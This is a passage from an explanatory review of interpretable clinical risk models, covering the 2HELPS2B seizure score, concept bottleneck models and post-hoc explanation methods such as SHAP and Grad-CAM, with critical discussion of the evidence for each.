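| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be short seizures (2B) | 2 |

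A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5 percent, and totals of 1 to 5 mean risks of 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 percent. These figures come from a formula in which the log-odds equal the total minus 3, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For example, a patient with a brain hemorrhage whose arm has been twitching and whose EEG shows a repeating pattern on one side has 2 points, or a 27 percent risk.

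Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested the score on the records of 2,111 other patients at six centers in the United States and Belgium. The AUC was 0.804, close to the original 0.819, and the calibration error rose from 2.7 to 4.0 percent, within the 5 percent limit the team had set in advance. Seizures were somewhat more common than predicted at scores of 1 and above. For example, 34 percent of patients with 2 points had a seizure, compared with a predicted 27 percent. The likely reason is that 22 percent of the new patients had seizures, compared with 12.5 percent in the original data.

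The team then calculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure. The risk of a seizure over the next 72 hours was 3.1 percent for a score of 0, about 12 percent for a score of 1 and 26.6 percent for higher scores. Struck and colleagues recommend monitoring these three groups for 1, 12 and at least 24 hours, which leaves less than a 5 percent chance of missing a seizure. A hospital that wanted that chance below 2 percent would need to monitor for 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours. The data cannot be used to decide which limit is right, and two neurologists who commented on the original score, quoted in The Hospitalist, also thought it unclear how much risk is acceptable.

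The test had weaknesses. It included only patients whose doctors had ordered an EEG, and nearly half came from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had helped to develop the score. The team also assumed a pattern was absent if the report did not mention it. A newer test used rapid-response EEG, which staff can set up quickly. The one-hour score had an AUC of 0.85 across 240 recordings, according to Physician's Weekly.

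The neurologists later asked for a quicker version with only four items and with limits on which patterns and cut-offs could appear together. RiskSLIM found the best score that met these requirements in less than 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.801. Scores made by rounding regressions either failed the requirements or reached an AUC of only about 0.75. Without the exact search, the neurologists could easily have concluded that four items were too few. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that small whole numbers do not help if staff cannot work out the score under real working conditions.

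### What happened when hospitals used it

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent report. In January 2025, three hospital campuses in Texas began adding the score and the recommended monitoring time to EEG reports. The team compared patients with scores of 0 to 2 from the two months before the change with those from the four months after it.

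| Score | Recommended monitoring | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a 22.5 percent reduction, but the averages in the table work out to 26.6 hours before and 22.6 after, a 15 percent drop. Doctors mostly did not follow the recommendation. Patients with a score of 0 spent 16 hours on a monitor, although the recommendation was one hour. Some of them were heavily sedated, or had survived a cardiac arrest and needed the EEG for a different purpose.

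This was a before-and-after study without a control group. The neurologists also received training and reminders, and the hospitals may have changed in other ways, so the score may not explain all of the change. The evidence on safety is even weaker. None of the 101 patients in the later period had a seizure during monitoring or an obvious one afterward, but a seizure without visible signs goes unnoticed once staff remove the electrodes. Only 16 of those patients had a score of 0. If their true risk was 3.1 percent, there was about a 60 percent chance that none of them would have a seizure, however long they were monitored.

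After the change, all 18 patients who had seizures scored above 2, and all 101 who did not scored 2 or less. Such perfect separation looks suspicious, because in the validation study 45 percent of patients with 3 points had no seizure. Some of the Texas readers may already have known that a patient had had a seizure when they worked out the score.

*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experience at the University of North Carolina. The study covered 235 patients in a neurological intensive care unit, where the attending doctor and the EEG reader began discussing the score every day. Monitoring became shorter in every group. Staff found seizures about as often as before in patients with scores of 0 or 1, but much less often in high-risk patients. That drop could be chance, because there were few high-risk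 patients, or staff could have been missing seizures. In a 2025 interview with VJNeurology, one of the researchers said the score reduces monitoring of low-risk patients without compromising detection, which leaves open whether staff missed seizures in high-risk patients.

Less monitoring may not be harmful. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizures, but six-month mortality was about the same in both groups. This result weakens the claim in Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025) that the score saves lives by directing monitoring to the right patients. In 2019, CURE Epilepsy reported that the score had saved two hospitals more than $7 million in a year and doubled the number of patients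 treated, but gave no study design. The published evidence supports the smaller claim that hospitals monitor low-risk patients for somewhat less time after adopting the score.

### What simplicity costs in accuracy

On the seizure data, a regression with 26 variables had an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.819 for 2HELPS2B and 0.801 for the four-item version. Cutting 26 variables to the six items in 2HELPS2B therefore raised the share of patient pairs ranked wrongly from about 15.5 to 18 percent. That loss of accuracy is probably acceptable for deciding how long to leave electrodes on, since a doctor can work out the score without a computer.

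Much of the loss comes from using fewer findings. Additive models that keep all the findings lose almost nothing. In the readmission and stroke studies, they matched boosted trees to within 0.002. In a 2018 study by Google and three universities, a deep neural network using entire hospital records, including notes, predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for a modified early warning score. A regression using the same full records reached about 0.93, so most of the score's deficit came from the information it left out. The regression had thousands of inputs, however, so it was hardly readable either.

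A 2019 review of 71 clinical studies found that machine learning had no average advantage over logistic regression in comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning did better only in the flawed comparisons, such as those where researchers tuned one method more carefully than the other. The review covered models with varying numbers of variables, so it doesn't show that a five-item score would have done as well.

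Pretrained tabular models are a newer challenge to short scores. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on millions of artificial tables to predict outcomes from findings, and can make predictions for a new table within seconds. Its developers reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees and other methods that had been tuned for four hours. Most of those tables were not clinical. The main results used AUC rescaled so that the best method on each table gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make a gap of 0.005 look as large as one of 0.1. A hospital with a small table should still compare such a model with its short score. It can keep the score if the model's AUC is only 0.01 higher, but a gap of 0.08 means the score is missing something that helps predict the outcome.

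Complex models predict more accurately than short scoring systems when the data are images, waveforms or free text. A scoring system can't assign points to the pixels of an x-ray, because no single pixel means anything by itself. In 2019, Mayo Clinic researchers trained a neural network to detect weak pumping of the heart from an ordinary electrocardiogram, with an AUC of 0.93. Doctors had no checklist that could do this. In 2023, a language model trained on the notes of a New York hospital system predicted readmission with an AUC of about 0.80, roughly 0.05 higher than a model using standard tabular data.

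The same is true of 2HELPS2B, even though five of its six items describe a waveform, because a neurologist has already turned that waveform into yes-or-no answers, which takes extensive training. Software that starts from the recording itself needs a different kind of model. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes one designed to be interpretable.

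### Many models that fit equally well

Simple models often do well because many different models usually fit the same table of records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It happens because findings overlap, so a model can use one in place of another. For example, a smooth edge and an oval shape both suggest that a breast lesion is harmless. Rudin and others argue that when many models fit about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but the search can fail, as the x-ray example shows.

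Liu and colleagues give two breast cancer scores that FasterRisk produced from the same records. Both add 4 points for an irregular shape, 3 for age 60 or over and 2 for a spiky edge, and subtract 5 for a smooth, well-defined edge. One also subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other adds 1 for age 45 or over. Their AUCs on the test patients were 0.853 and 0.859, but the test included only about 190 patients, too few for that difference to be meaningful.

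Experts can use this freedom to choose the score that fits medical knowledge or suits their work, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A radiologist might prefer the score that includes oval shape because it uses more of what is visible on the scan. A clinic that often receives incomplete radiology reports might prefer the one that relies more on age.

The choice between the two scores may still matter to a patient, however. Consider a 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion and none of the other listed features. The score that includes oval shape gives her −2 points and a 23 percent risk of cancer, while the other gives her 1 point and a 35 percent risk. RiskSLIM's own score for the same dataset gives 27 percent. If a clinic offered urgent appointments to everyone with a risk above 30 percent, whether she got one would depend on which score someone had chosen, and the accuracy figures could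 not show whether that choice was a good one.

Opaque models have this problem too. Two neural networks that start from different random weights can have the same AUC and disagree about individual patients. Hospitals usually see only the network the vendor chose, whereas FasterRisk shows them the alternatives. Choosing among these is still partly arbitrary, but people can discuss the choice and record their reasons.

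If the records are misleading, the safest model may not be among those that fit them well. A search for well-fitting models would have rejected the corrected asthma model, for example, because of its low AUC on the old records. Experts can choose freely only where several models fit about equally well, and they have to override the data when none of those models is safe.

A clinic could run several of the good scores for patients like the 50-year-old woman and show the doctor the range, which in her case is 23 to 35 percent. A wide range would mean that the records do not settle the patient's risk, and that another scan or a second opinion may be more useful than any of the scores.

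## Models that predict through clinical concepts

Doctors can use 2HELPS2B only after a neurologist has turned the EEG into yes-or-no answers. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network for that step. The network takes an image and scores findings that clinicians can name, such as bone spurs on a knee x-ray. A second, usually simpler model predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. Nobody can follow how the network detects a bone spur, but a radiologist can check whether the x-ray shows one.

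### Two stages and three ways to train them

The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g turns it into a list of scores for the findings (the concepts), and f turns those scores into a diagnosis. The list is the bottleneck, because in principle nothing else about the image reaches f.

Predicting through concepts is an old idea. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern neural networks and compared three ways of training such a model. All three need images that experts have labeled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

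- In independent training, g learns to predict the findings from the images, while f learns separately to predict the diagnosis from the experts' own labels for the findings.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, errors included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the findings.

The number λ sets how much weight the findings get in training. If λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary opaque network with one layer labelled in clinical terms.

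### Correcting a finding for one patient

Suppose Grace, who is 63, has a sore knee, and a hospital's model estimates her chance of severe arthritis. The model's second stage adds log-odds, using the made-up weights below.

| Finding | Weight | Score from the x-ray | Added log-odds | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Bone spur | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0 |
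| Narrow joint space | 2.5 | 0.8 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Hardened bone | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Chance of severe arthritis | | | 73% | 31% |

The radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The model's estimated chance of severe arthritis falls from 73 to 31 percent, so it no longer predicts the condition.

This correction helps only Grace. The model has not changed, so it will make the same mistake on the next x-ray with the same flaw, and someone will have to notice it again. The fault is in g, which is opaque, so developers would have to retrain it on more x-rays with such flaws. Changing the weight for bone spurs would be a lasting edit, much like redrawing a curve in an additive model, but it would affect every patient and would not correct g. Koh and colleagues left open how a model could learn from users' corrections.

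### The knee x-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 records from 4,172 people, each covering one knee at one visit. The models scored ten findings and then predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.441 for a standard network, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model did about as well with about a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it.

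Correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Software made these corrections, without a clinician, by replacing the model's scores with the dataset's labels, starting with the findings whose correction had helped most on other patients. Because one radiologist had supplied most of those labels, the team suggested that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take careful studies with people.

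Knee arthritis is close to the best case for this approach, because radiologists assign the severity grade by looking for these same findings. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the list of features was less complete, the bottleneck models misidentified 20 to 24 percent of birds, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network.

The knee model was also harder to interpret than the one in Grace's example. Its second stage was a small neural network, so a radiologist could see the ten scores but not how they combined. When the team replaced that stage with a weighted sum, corrections helped less, and the team could not explain why. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes the second stage as typically linear or monotonic, so a higher score always moves the diagnosis in the same direction. If hospitals choose this more readable design,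 corrections may help less than they did with the knee model.

A bottleneck may also make a model less likely to rely on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues trained models on pictures in which each bird species had its own type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. The standard network got 63 percent of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48 to 50 percent wrong. This was a toy experiment, as the team says. The bottleneck helped because many species share a feature such as a black wing, so the feature wasn't tied to a single background. If every x-ray labeled "fluid in the lung" came from one hospital, g could learn to detect that hospital's markers instead of the fluid.

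### Cheaper labels

The main practical obstacle is that an expert has to label every finding on every training image. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tried to train a model with labels for only a small share of patients. For the others, they used only the frequency of each finding in benign and in malignant cases, and trained the model so that its average scores matched those frequencies. They also set the starting weights in f from known associations between findings and malignancy. For example, if 90 percent of masses with spiky edges and 30 percent of masses without them are malignant, the spiky-edge weight starts at about 3.0 on the log-odds scale.

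The table gives AUCs when 10 percent of patients had labels. The last two columns are for the new method. The corrections again came from the dataset.

| Images | Findings, standard training | Findings, new method | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 |

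The method saves less labelling than it appears to, because Ma and Gilhuijs used labels for all the training patients to calculate how common the findings were. When they instead used rough figures from general radiology knowledge, the method kept about three-quarters of its advantage for breast masses.

The large gain from correcting the findings for lung nodules may not reflect better cancer detection. In that dataset, "malignant" means that radiologists rated the nodule as suspicious, and the findings also came from radiologists' ratings. Correcting the findings therefore brings the model closer to the radiologists' opinion. The breast diagnoses did not come from such ratings, and the gains there were much smaller.

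Developers would save far more if software could label the findings. Ma and Gilhuijs tested two vision-language models, which learn from medical images paired with reports, by asking them whether each finding was present. The models' AUCs were around 0.50, no better than guessing. The test did not include the large general-purpose models of 2026, which may do better.

Language models can also propose findings or extract them from text. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that they can invent labels, and proposes measuring how uncertain each label is and accounting for it in training. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a language model to search clinical notes for findings missing from the structured data on acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The language model also extracts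 an overall clinical impression of whether the patient has the syndrome. Relying on this impression could repeat the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, which relied partly on signs of what clinicians already suspected.

### Concepts found inside image models

Researchers can look for clinical findings in a trained image model instead of choosing them in advance. One way is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it.

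*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies this to models trained on unlabeled medical scans. Ten features recovered 87.8 percent of the original models' performance on later tasks. A separate language model, rather than clinicians, judged whether each feature stood for a single concept. That is a weak check for medical use, because a feature called "enlarged heart" might respond to something that often accompanies an enlarged heart, such as the use of a portable x-ray machine.

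In March 2026, MIT News reported on a method that extracts concepts from the original network and uses them to build a bottleneck. It identified bird species and skin lesions more accurately than other concept bottleneck models, but opaque models still outperformed it.

Koh and colleagues' results give a reason to choose the findings before training when clinicians already know which ones matter. When they tried to recover the ten knee findings from the standard network after training, the average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even where a finding can be recovered, it is unclear how to change it inside the network without changing anything else.

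### Hidden information in the scores

Grace's bone spur score of 0.9 may reflect more than bone spurs. In joint training, g also learns from errors in the diagnosis, so it can adjust the score in ways that help f but have nothing to do with spurs. For example, it might give 0.93 to older patients and 0.88 to younger ones. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that had to tell men from women in photographs and used its "young" score to encode the name of a basketball team.

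Ordinary tests can miss leakage because it doesn't make the diagnosis less accurate, and the findings can be accurate too. Ma and Gilhuijs's results for breast masses look like an example of leakage, although they did not measure it. With labels for 0 to 20 percent of patients, the standard bottleneck model had an average AUC of only 0.585 for the findings but 0.819 for the diagnosis. The model could barely distinguish which masses had spiky edges or an irregular shape, so its diagnosis probably depended on something else that the scores contained.

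One way to detect leakage is to compare the model's scores with the true findings. Suppose f identifies severe arthritis 65 percent of the time when given the true finding for hardened bone, but 80 percent of the time when given the model's "hardened bone" score. The score must then contain information besides whether the bone is hardened. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of leakage based on information theory, but they tested it mainly on artificial data.

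A diagnosis that depends on the scores may still rely on hidden information in them rather than on the clinical findings they are meant to represent. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that an ultrasound model became less accurate as researchers set more of its highest scores to zero. Two radiologists also agreed that the image regions behind the scores matched the intended findings. Their check is useful, but setting a score to zero removes both the finding and any hidden information, so the loss of accuracy can't show which mattered.

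Independent training blocks the main route for leakage because f learns only from experts' labels, so it never learns to use hidden information in the scores. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the independent model's error was slightly larger than the joint model's on the knee task and clearly larger on the bird task (24.0 versus 19.9 percent). Some of the difference may be unrelated to leakage, since f also can't learn which findings g tends to get wrong. After all ten knee findings were corrected, the independent model was the most accurate of the three.

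*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses another remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches f. This leaves much less room for hidden information, but it also discards uncertainty, because f can receive the same score for a doubtful spur as for an obvious one. Designs that give each finding a list of numbers to improve accuracy tend to make leakage worse.

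Leakage also weakens corrections, because a doctor who changes a score may leave the hidden information in place elsewhere. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that appeared to bypass the concepts less gained more from accurate corrections and lost more from wrong ones, so a model that responds properly to experts is more exposed to their mistakes.

### What happens when clinicians make the corrections

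In most experiments, software corrects the model's findings and is always right. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology make these corrections instead. Each clinician diagnosed ten pictures as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, using a model that was right about seven of them. They could move a slider for each of 22 findings, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see how the model's diagnosis changed.

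Seven of the clinicians made 93 changes to the findings, which generally became more accurate. The model's diagnoses mostly did not, and only 14 of the changes altered a diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model gave weight to different findings than the dermatologists did. The clinicians who made changes diagnosed 78.6 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 78.0 percent for those who made none. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and it cannot show whether the model helped because nobody worked without it.

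Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had more encouraging results with a model for diagnosing rare eye tumors, which they built from the scans and radiology reports of more than 750 patients. *A concept-based interpretable model for the diagnosis of choroid neoplasias* reports that the model matched senior ophthalmologists and improved the accuracy of less experienced clinicians by 42 percent. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the findings and how much came from seeing an accurate diagnosis.

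In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether people decide better when they can see or correct the findings behind a model's answer than when they see only the answer. The 705 participants were members of the public, and none of the tasks was medical. People telling two species of sparrow apart were right 73 percent of the time without help, 79 percent with the model's answer, 82 percent when they also saw the findings and 83 percent when they could correct them. The differences among the three kinds of help could be due to chance. About a third of the people who could make corrections never did. The rest were right 86 percent of the time, but they may simply have been more careful people. Making corrections did not improve accuracy in identifying fraudulent emails, where findings such as "time pressure" are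 matters of opinion.

Correcting only some of a model's findings can make it less accurate, even when every correction is right. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses from repeated scans whether a brain tumor is responding to treatment. Its findings depend on one another, since the tumor's size determines the percentage change, which determines whether the tumor counts as growing. When researchers corrected more than two findings at random, the model did worse than with no corrections, because the corrected values contradicted the others. When they started with the most influential findings, accuracy rose sharply over about the first five corrections and then leveled off. Software could show doctors which findings to check first and recalculate any that follow from them.

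*NeRD* (2026) describes a model for skin lesions that writes out its findings as text. An average of 2.26 corrections per case raised the model's accuracy from 80.76 to 85.82 percent. But the researchers corrected only the 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one finding were wrong. Doctors don't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong, and this test couldn't show whether corrections would also make some right diagnoses wrong.

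*ReCAP* (2026) addresses a different failure, in which the diagnosis is right but some of the findings behind it are wrong. Its method uses fewer findings, which also gives the doctor less to check, and favors those the model can predict reliably.

### Findings that are not on the list

A bottleneck model can use only the findings its designers include. The knee dataset had 18, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts and calcium deposits, because each was absent from at least 95 percent of the x-rays. The model had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its severity grades worse. Dropping them is reasonable for average accuracy, but a patient whose main problem is calcium deposits gets a diagnosis that ignores them, and the radiologist has no calcium score to correct.

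Developers can lengthen the list of concepts. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) has the model learn new concepts that fill gaps in the list, though someone still has to work out what they mean. *CLEAR*, a model for chest x-rays, compares each image with 368,294 observations written by radiologists. A list that long probably omits little, but no doctor could check it. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see at most 32 concepts.

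Koh and colleagues discuss another remedy, a side channel that gives f the image as well as the findings. This can recover accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete, but it defeats much of the bottleneck's purpose. If the radiologist deleted the bone spur from the findings, the side channel could still respond to the same flaw in the image, and Grace's predicted risk might hardly change.

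## Explanations added to opaque models

Developers have to plan a concept bottleneck in advance and find experts to label the findings. Many instead train an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its predictions afterward. The main methods explain different things, so a clinician who mistakes one kind of explanation for another can draw a false conclusion from a correct explanation.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
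|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A patient's values, the model and some comparison patients | A number for each finding | How much did each finding move this prediction away from the usual one? |
| Heatmap | An image and the model's internal values | Colors laid over the image | Which parts of the image counted most? |
| Similar cases | A patient or image and a store of past cases | A few past cases with their outcomes | Which known patients are most like this one, as the model measures likeness? |
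| Counterfactual | A patient's values and the model | An altered patient with a different result | What would have to be different for the result to change? |
| Written reasons | A question and any documents the software retrieves | Prose, often with references | What would justify this answer? |

### Dividing a prediction among the findings

Suppose the model behind Ruth's sepsis alert used only her pulse and temperature, and gave these risks.

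| | Normal temperature | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pulse | 4% | 6% |
| Fast pulse | 8% | 20% |

Ruth has a fast pulse and a fever, so her risk is 16 percentage points higher than that of a patient with neither. A feature attribution divides those 16 points between the two findings. The division is awkward because each finding's effect depends on whether the other is present. A fast pulse adds 4 points without a fever and 14 with one.

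In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. The same method can divide a model's score among a patient's findings. The findings are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each is credited with the average number of points it adds. If pulse comes first, it adds 4 points and fever then adds 12. If fever comes first, it adds 2 points and pulse then adds 14. Pulse therefore gets (4 + 14)/2 = 9 points and fever gets (12 + 2)/2 = 7, for a total of 16.

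For n findings, the Shapley value of finding i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other findings, and |S| is the number of findings in the set. v(S) is the model's prediction when it gets the patient's own values for the findings in S and a comparison patient's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of conditions, for example that the shares add up to the total and that a finding that never changes the prediction gets nothing.

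With the 46 findings in the pneumonia records, there would be about 70 trillion sets to try, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, estimates the values for most kinds of model. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread. Ruth's surgeon knows that a fast pulse is common after an operation, so she might subtract its 9 points and put the risk at 11 percent. But the model's prediction for a patient with a fever and a normal pulse is 6 percent. The shares also depend on the comparison patient. If the vendor compared Ruth with a typical surgical patient who has a fast pulse and no fever, pulse would get 0 points and fever would get 12. Both charts would be correct, but neither would show what is making Ruth ill. Stan and colleagues point out that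 an attribution does not identify a cause or an effective treatment.

Estimated values can also misrepresent the model. To fill in the comparison values, the software may generate patients who could not exist, and a model's predictions for such patients are unreliable. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that someone can exploit this to make SHAP produce misleading explanations, and that the recommended defense is to exclude unrealistic patients from the calculation.

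### Heatmaps on images

The simplest heatmaps show how much the score for a disease would change if each pixel changed slightly. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* notes that these heatmaps do not distinguish pixels that support the diagnosis from those that count against it.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on a coarser scale. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes the steps for a common type of x-ray network. The network's last stage divides the picture into a 10-by-10 grid and records how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns appears in each square. Grad-CAM multiplies these numbers by the weights the network uses for a finding such as pneumonia, adds up the results for each square, and drops the negative totals. The software then stretches the grid over the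 x-ray.

To make a heatmap, Grad-CAM computes a total for each square of the image and then drops the negative totals. Before that last step, the average of the totals equals the network's pneumonia score, apart from a constant. The heatmap therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image and isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

A heatmap also does not show how the network used the area it highlights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Developers usually show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

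### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Software can also show past patients whom the model treats as similar. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes a version for models that draw a boundary between two groups. It retrieves the borderline cases closest to the person being assessed, which indicates how close that person was to the opposite result.

A doctor can judge past cases with ordinary clinical knowledge, but the model determines which cases count as similar. It may match two x-rays because they came from the same machine. The patients' outcomes also depend on the care they received, so seeing ten asthmatics who survived pneumonia could mislead a doctor in the same way as the asthma rule.

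A counterfactual describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had $1,000 less debt. The EU's Court of Justice suggested something similar, which was to tell people how far different data would have changed a decision. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual exactly by rerunning the model with the changed values.

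But several counterfactuals can be true at once. With an alert threshold of 15 percent, Ruth's alert would not have fired if either her pulse or her temperature had been normal. To choose the "smallest" change, someone has to decide how many heartbeats are equivalent to one degree. Rudin adds that the answer can differ between people, since paying off $1,000 may be easier for one applicant than for another.

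### Reasons and references from language models

A language model generates both its answer and its reasons by predicting what text is likely to come next. The reasons can influence the answer if the model writes them first, but if it writes them afterward, they can only justify it. In either case, they may leave out something that affected the answer.

A reference can support a recommendation without showing how the model reached it. Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant about a patient who takes digoxin and has a potassium level of 3.1. The assistant recommends potassium and links to a guideline. The doctor can check that the guideline gives this advice and that it fits the patient. If so, the recommendation is well supported, even if the model based it only on the wording of the doctor's question.

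London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, quotes a definition of justification as showing that advice is reasonable by the principles of the field. Either the system or the expert who relies on it can do this, so a doctor can justify the software's advice with reasons the software never used.

The guideline does not show whether the assistant took account of the patient's failing kidneys, or whether its advice about the next patient will be sound. Predicting when the assistant will go wrong requires knowing what its answers depend on.

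Someone also has to check separately that each reference exists, says what the assistant claims and applies to the patient. Some studies confusingly use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a text or with medical opinion. For example, *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports "faithful reasoning" in 91 to 96 percent of samples, meaning that the explanations agreed with the text ChatGPT was reading.

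*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) tested FAITH, a program that compares the claims in an answer with a network of medical facts. Clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each flawed answer. FAITH flagged 59 percent of these claims, and 65 percent of all the claims it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. It could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it would miss too many errors to replace the reviewer.

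### How researchers test faithfulness

One test of a heatmap is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on anything the network learned. Some methods have failed this test. Grad-CAM passed it on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues studied, but a map that passes can still mark the wrong pixels.

A deletion test checks whether the pixels a saliency map marks as important affect the model's score. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) uses a version for mammograms in which software removes between 1 and 20 percent of the breast's pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important in one run and least important in another. The score falls further in the first run if the map is faithful, and the two runs give the same result if it is uninformative.

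The software fills the gaps with values estimated from neighboring pixels. A black patch would be unlike anything in the training images, so the score might fall because of the patch rather than the missing tissue. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers remove the pixels and retrain the model. Several methods did about as well in that test as a random ranking of the pixels.

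Many studies instead measure whether the map highlights the place a radiologist would point to. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans in which a model can predict the type of tumor from parts of the image outside the tumor. If a model did that, a map centered on the tumor would score well for location but misrepresent what the model used, and a faithful map would score poorly.

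### Results for medical images

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its hottest point landed on the finding 29 percent less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 66 percent. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point was on the device only 36 percent of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether the network used other clues or the map misrepresented what the network used.

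Heatmaps do better on some tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point fell on the lesion in 91 percent of cases.

Heatmaps would be more useful to hospitals if they could show which predictions are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two networks trained on x-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They ran the networks on new images from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi, and between 47 and 66 percent of the flagged findings were false alarms. For each flagged finding, the team measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the image.

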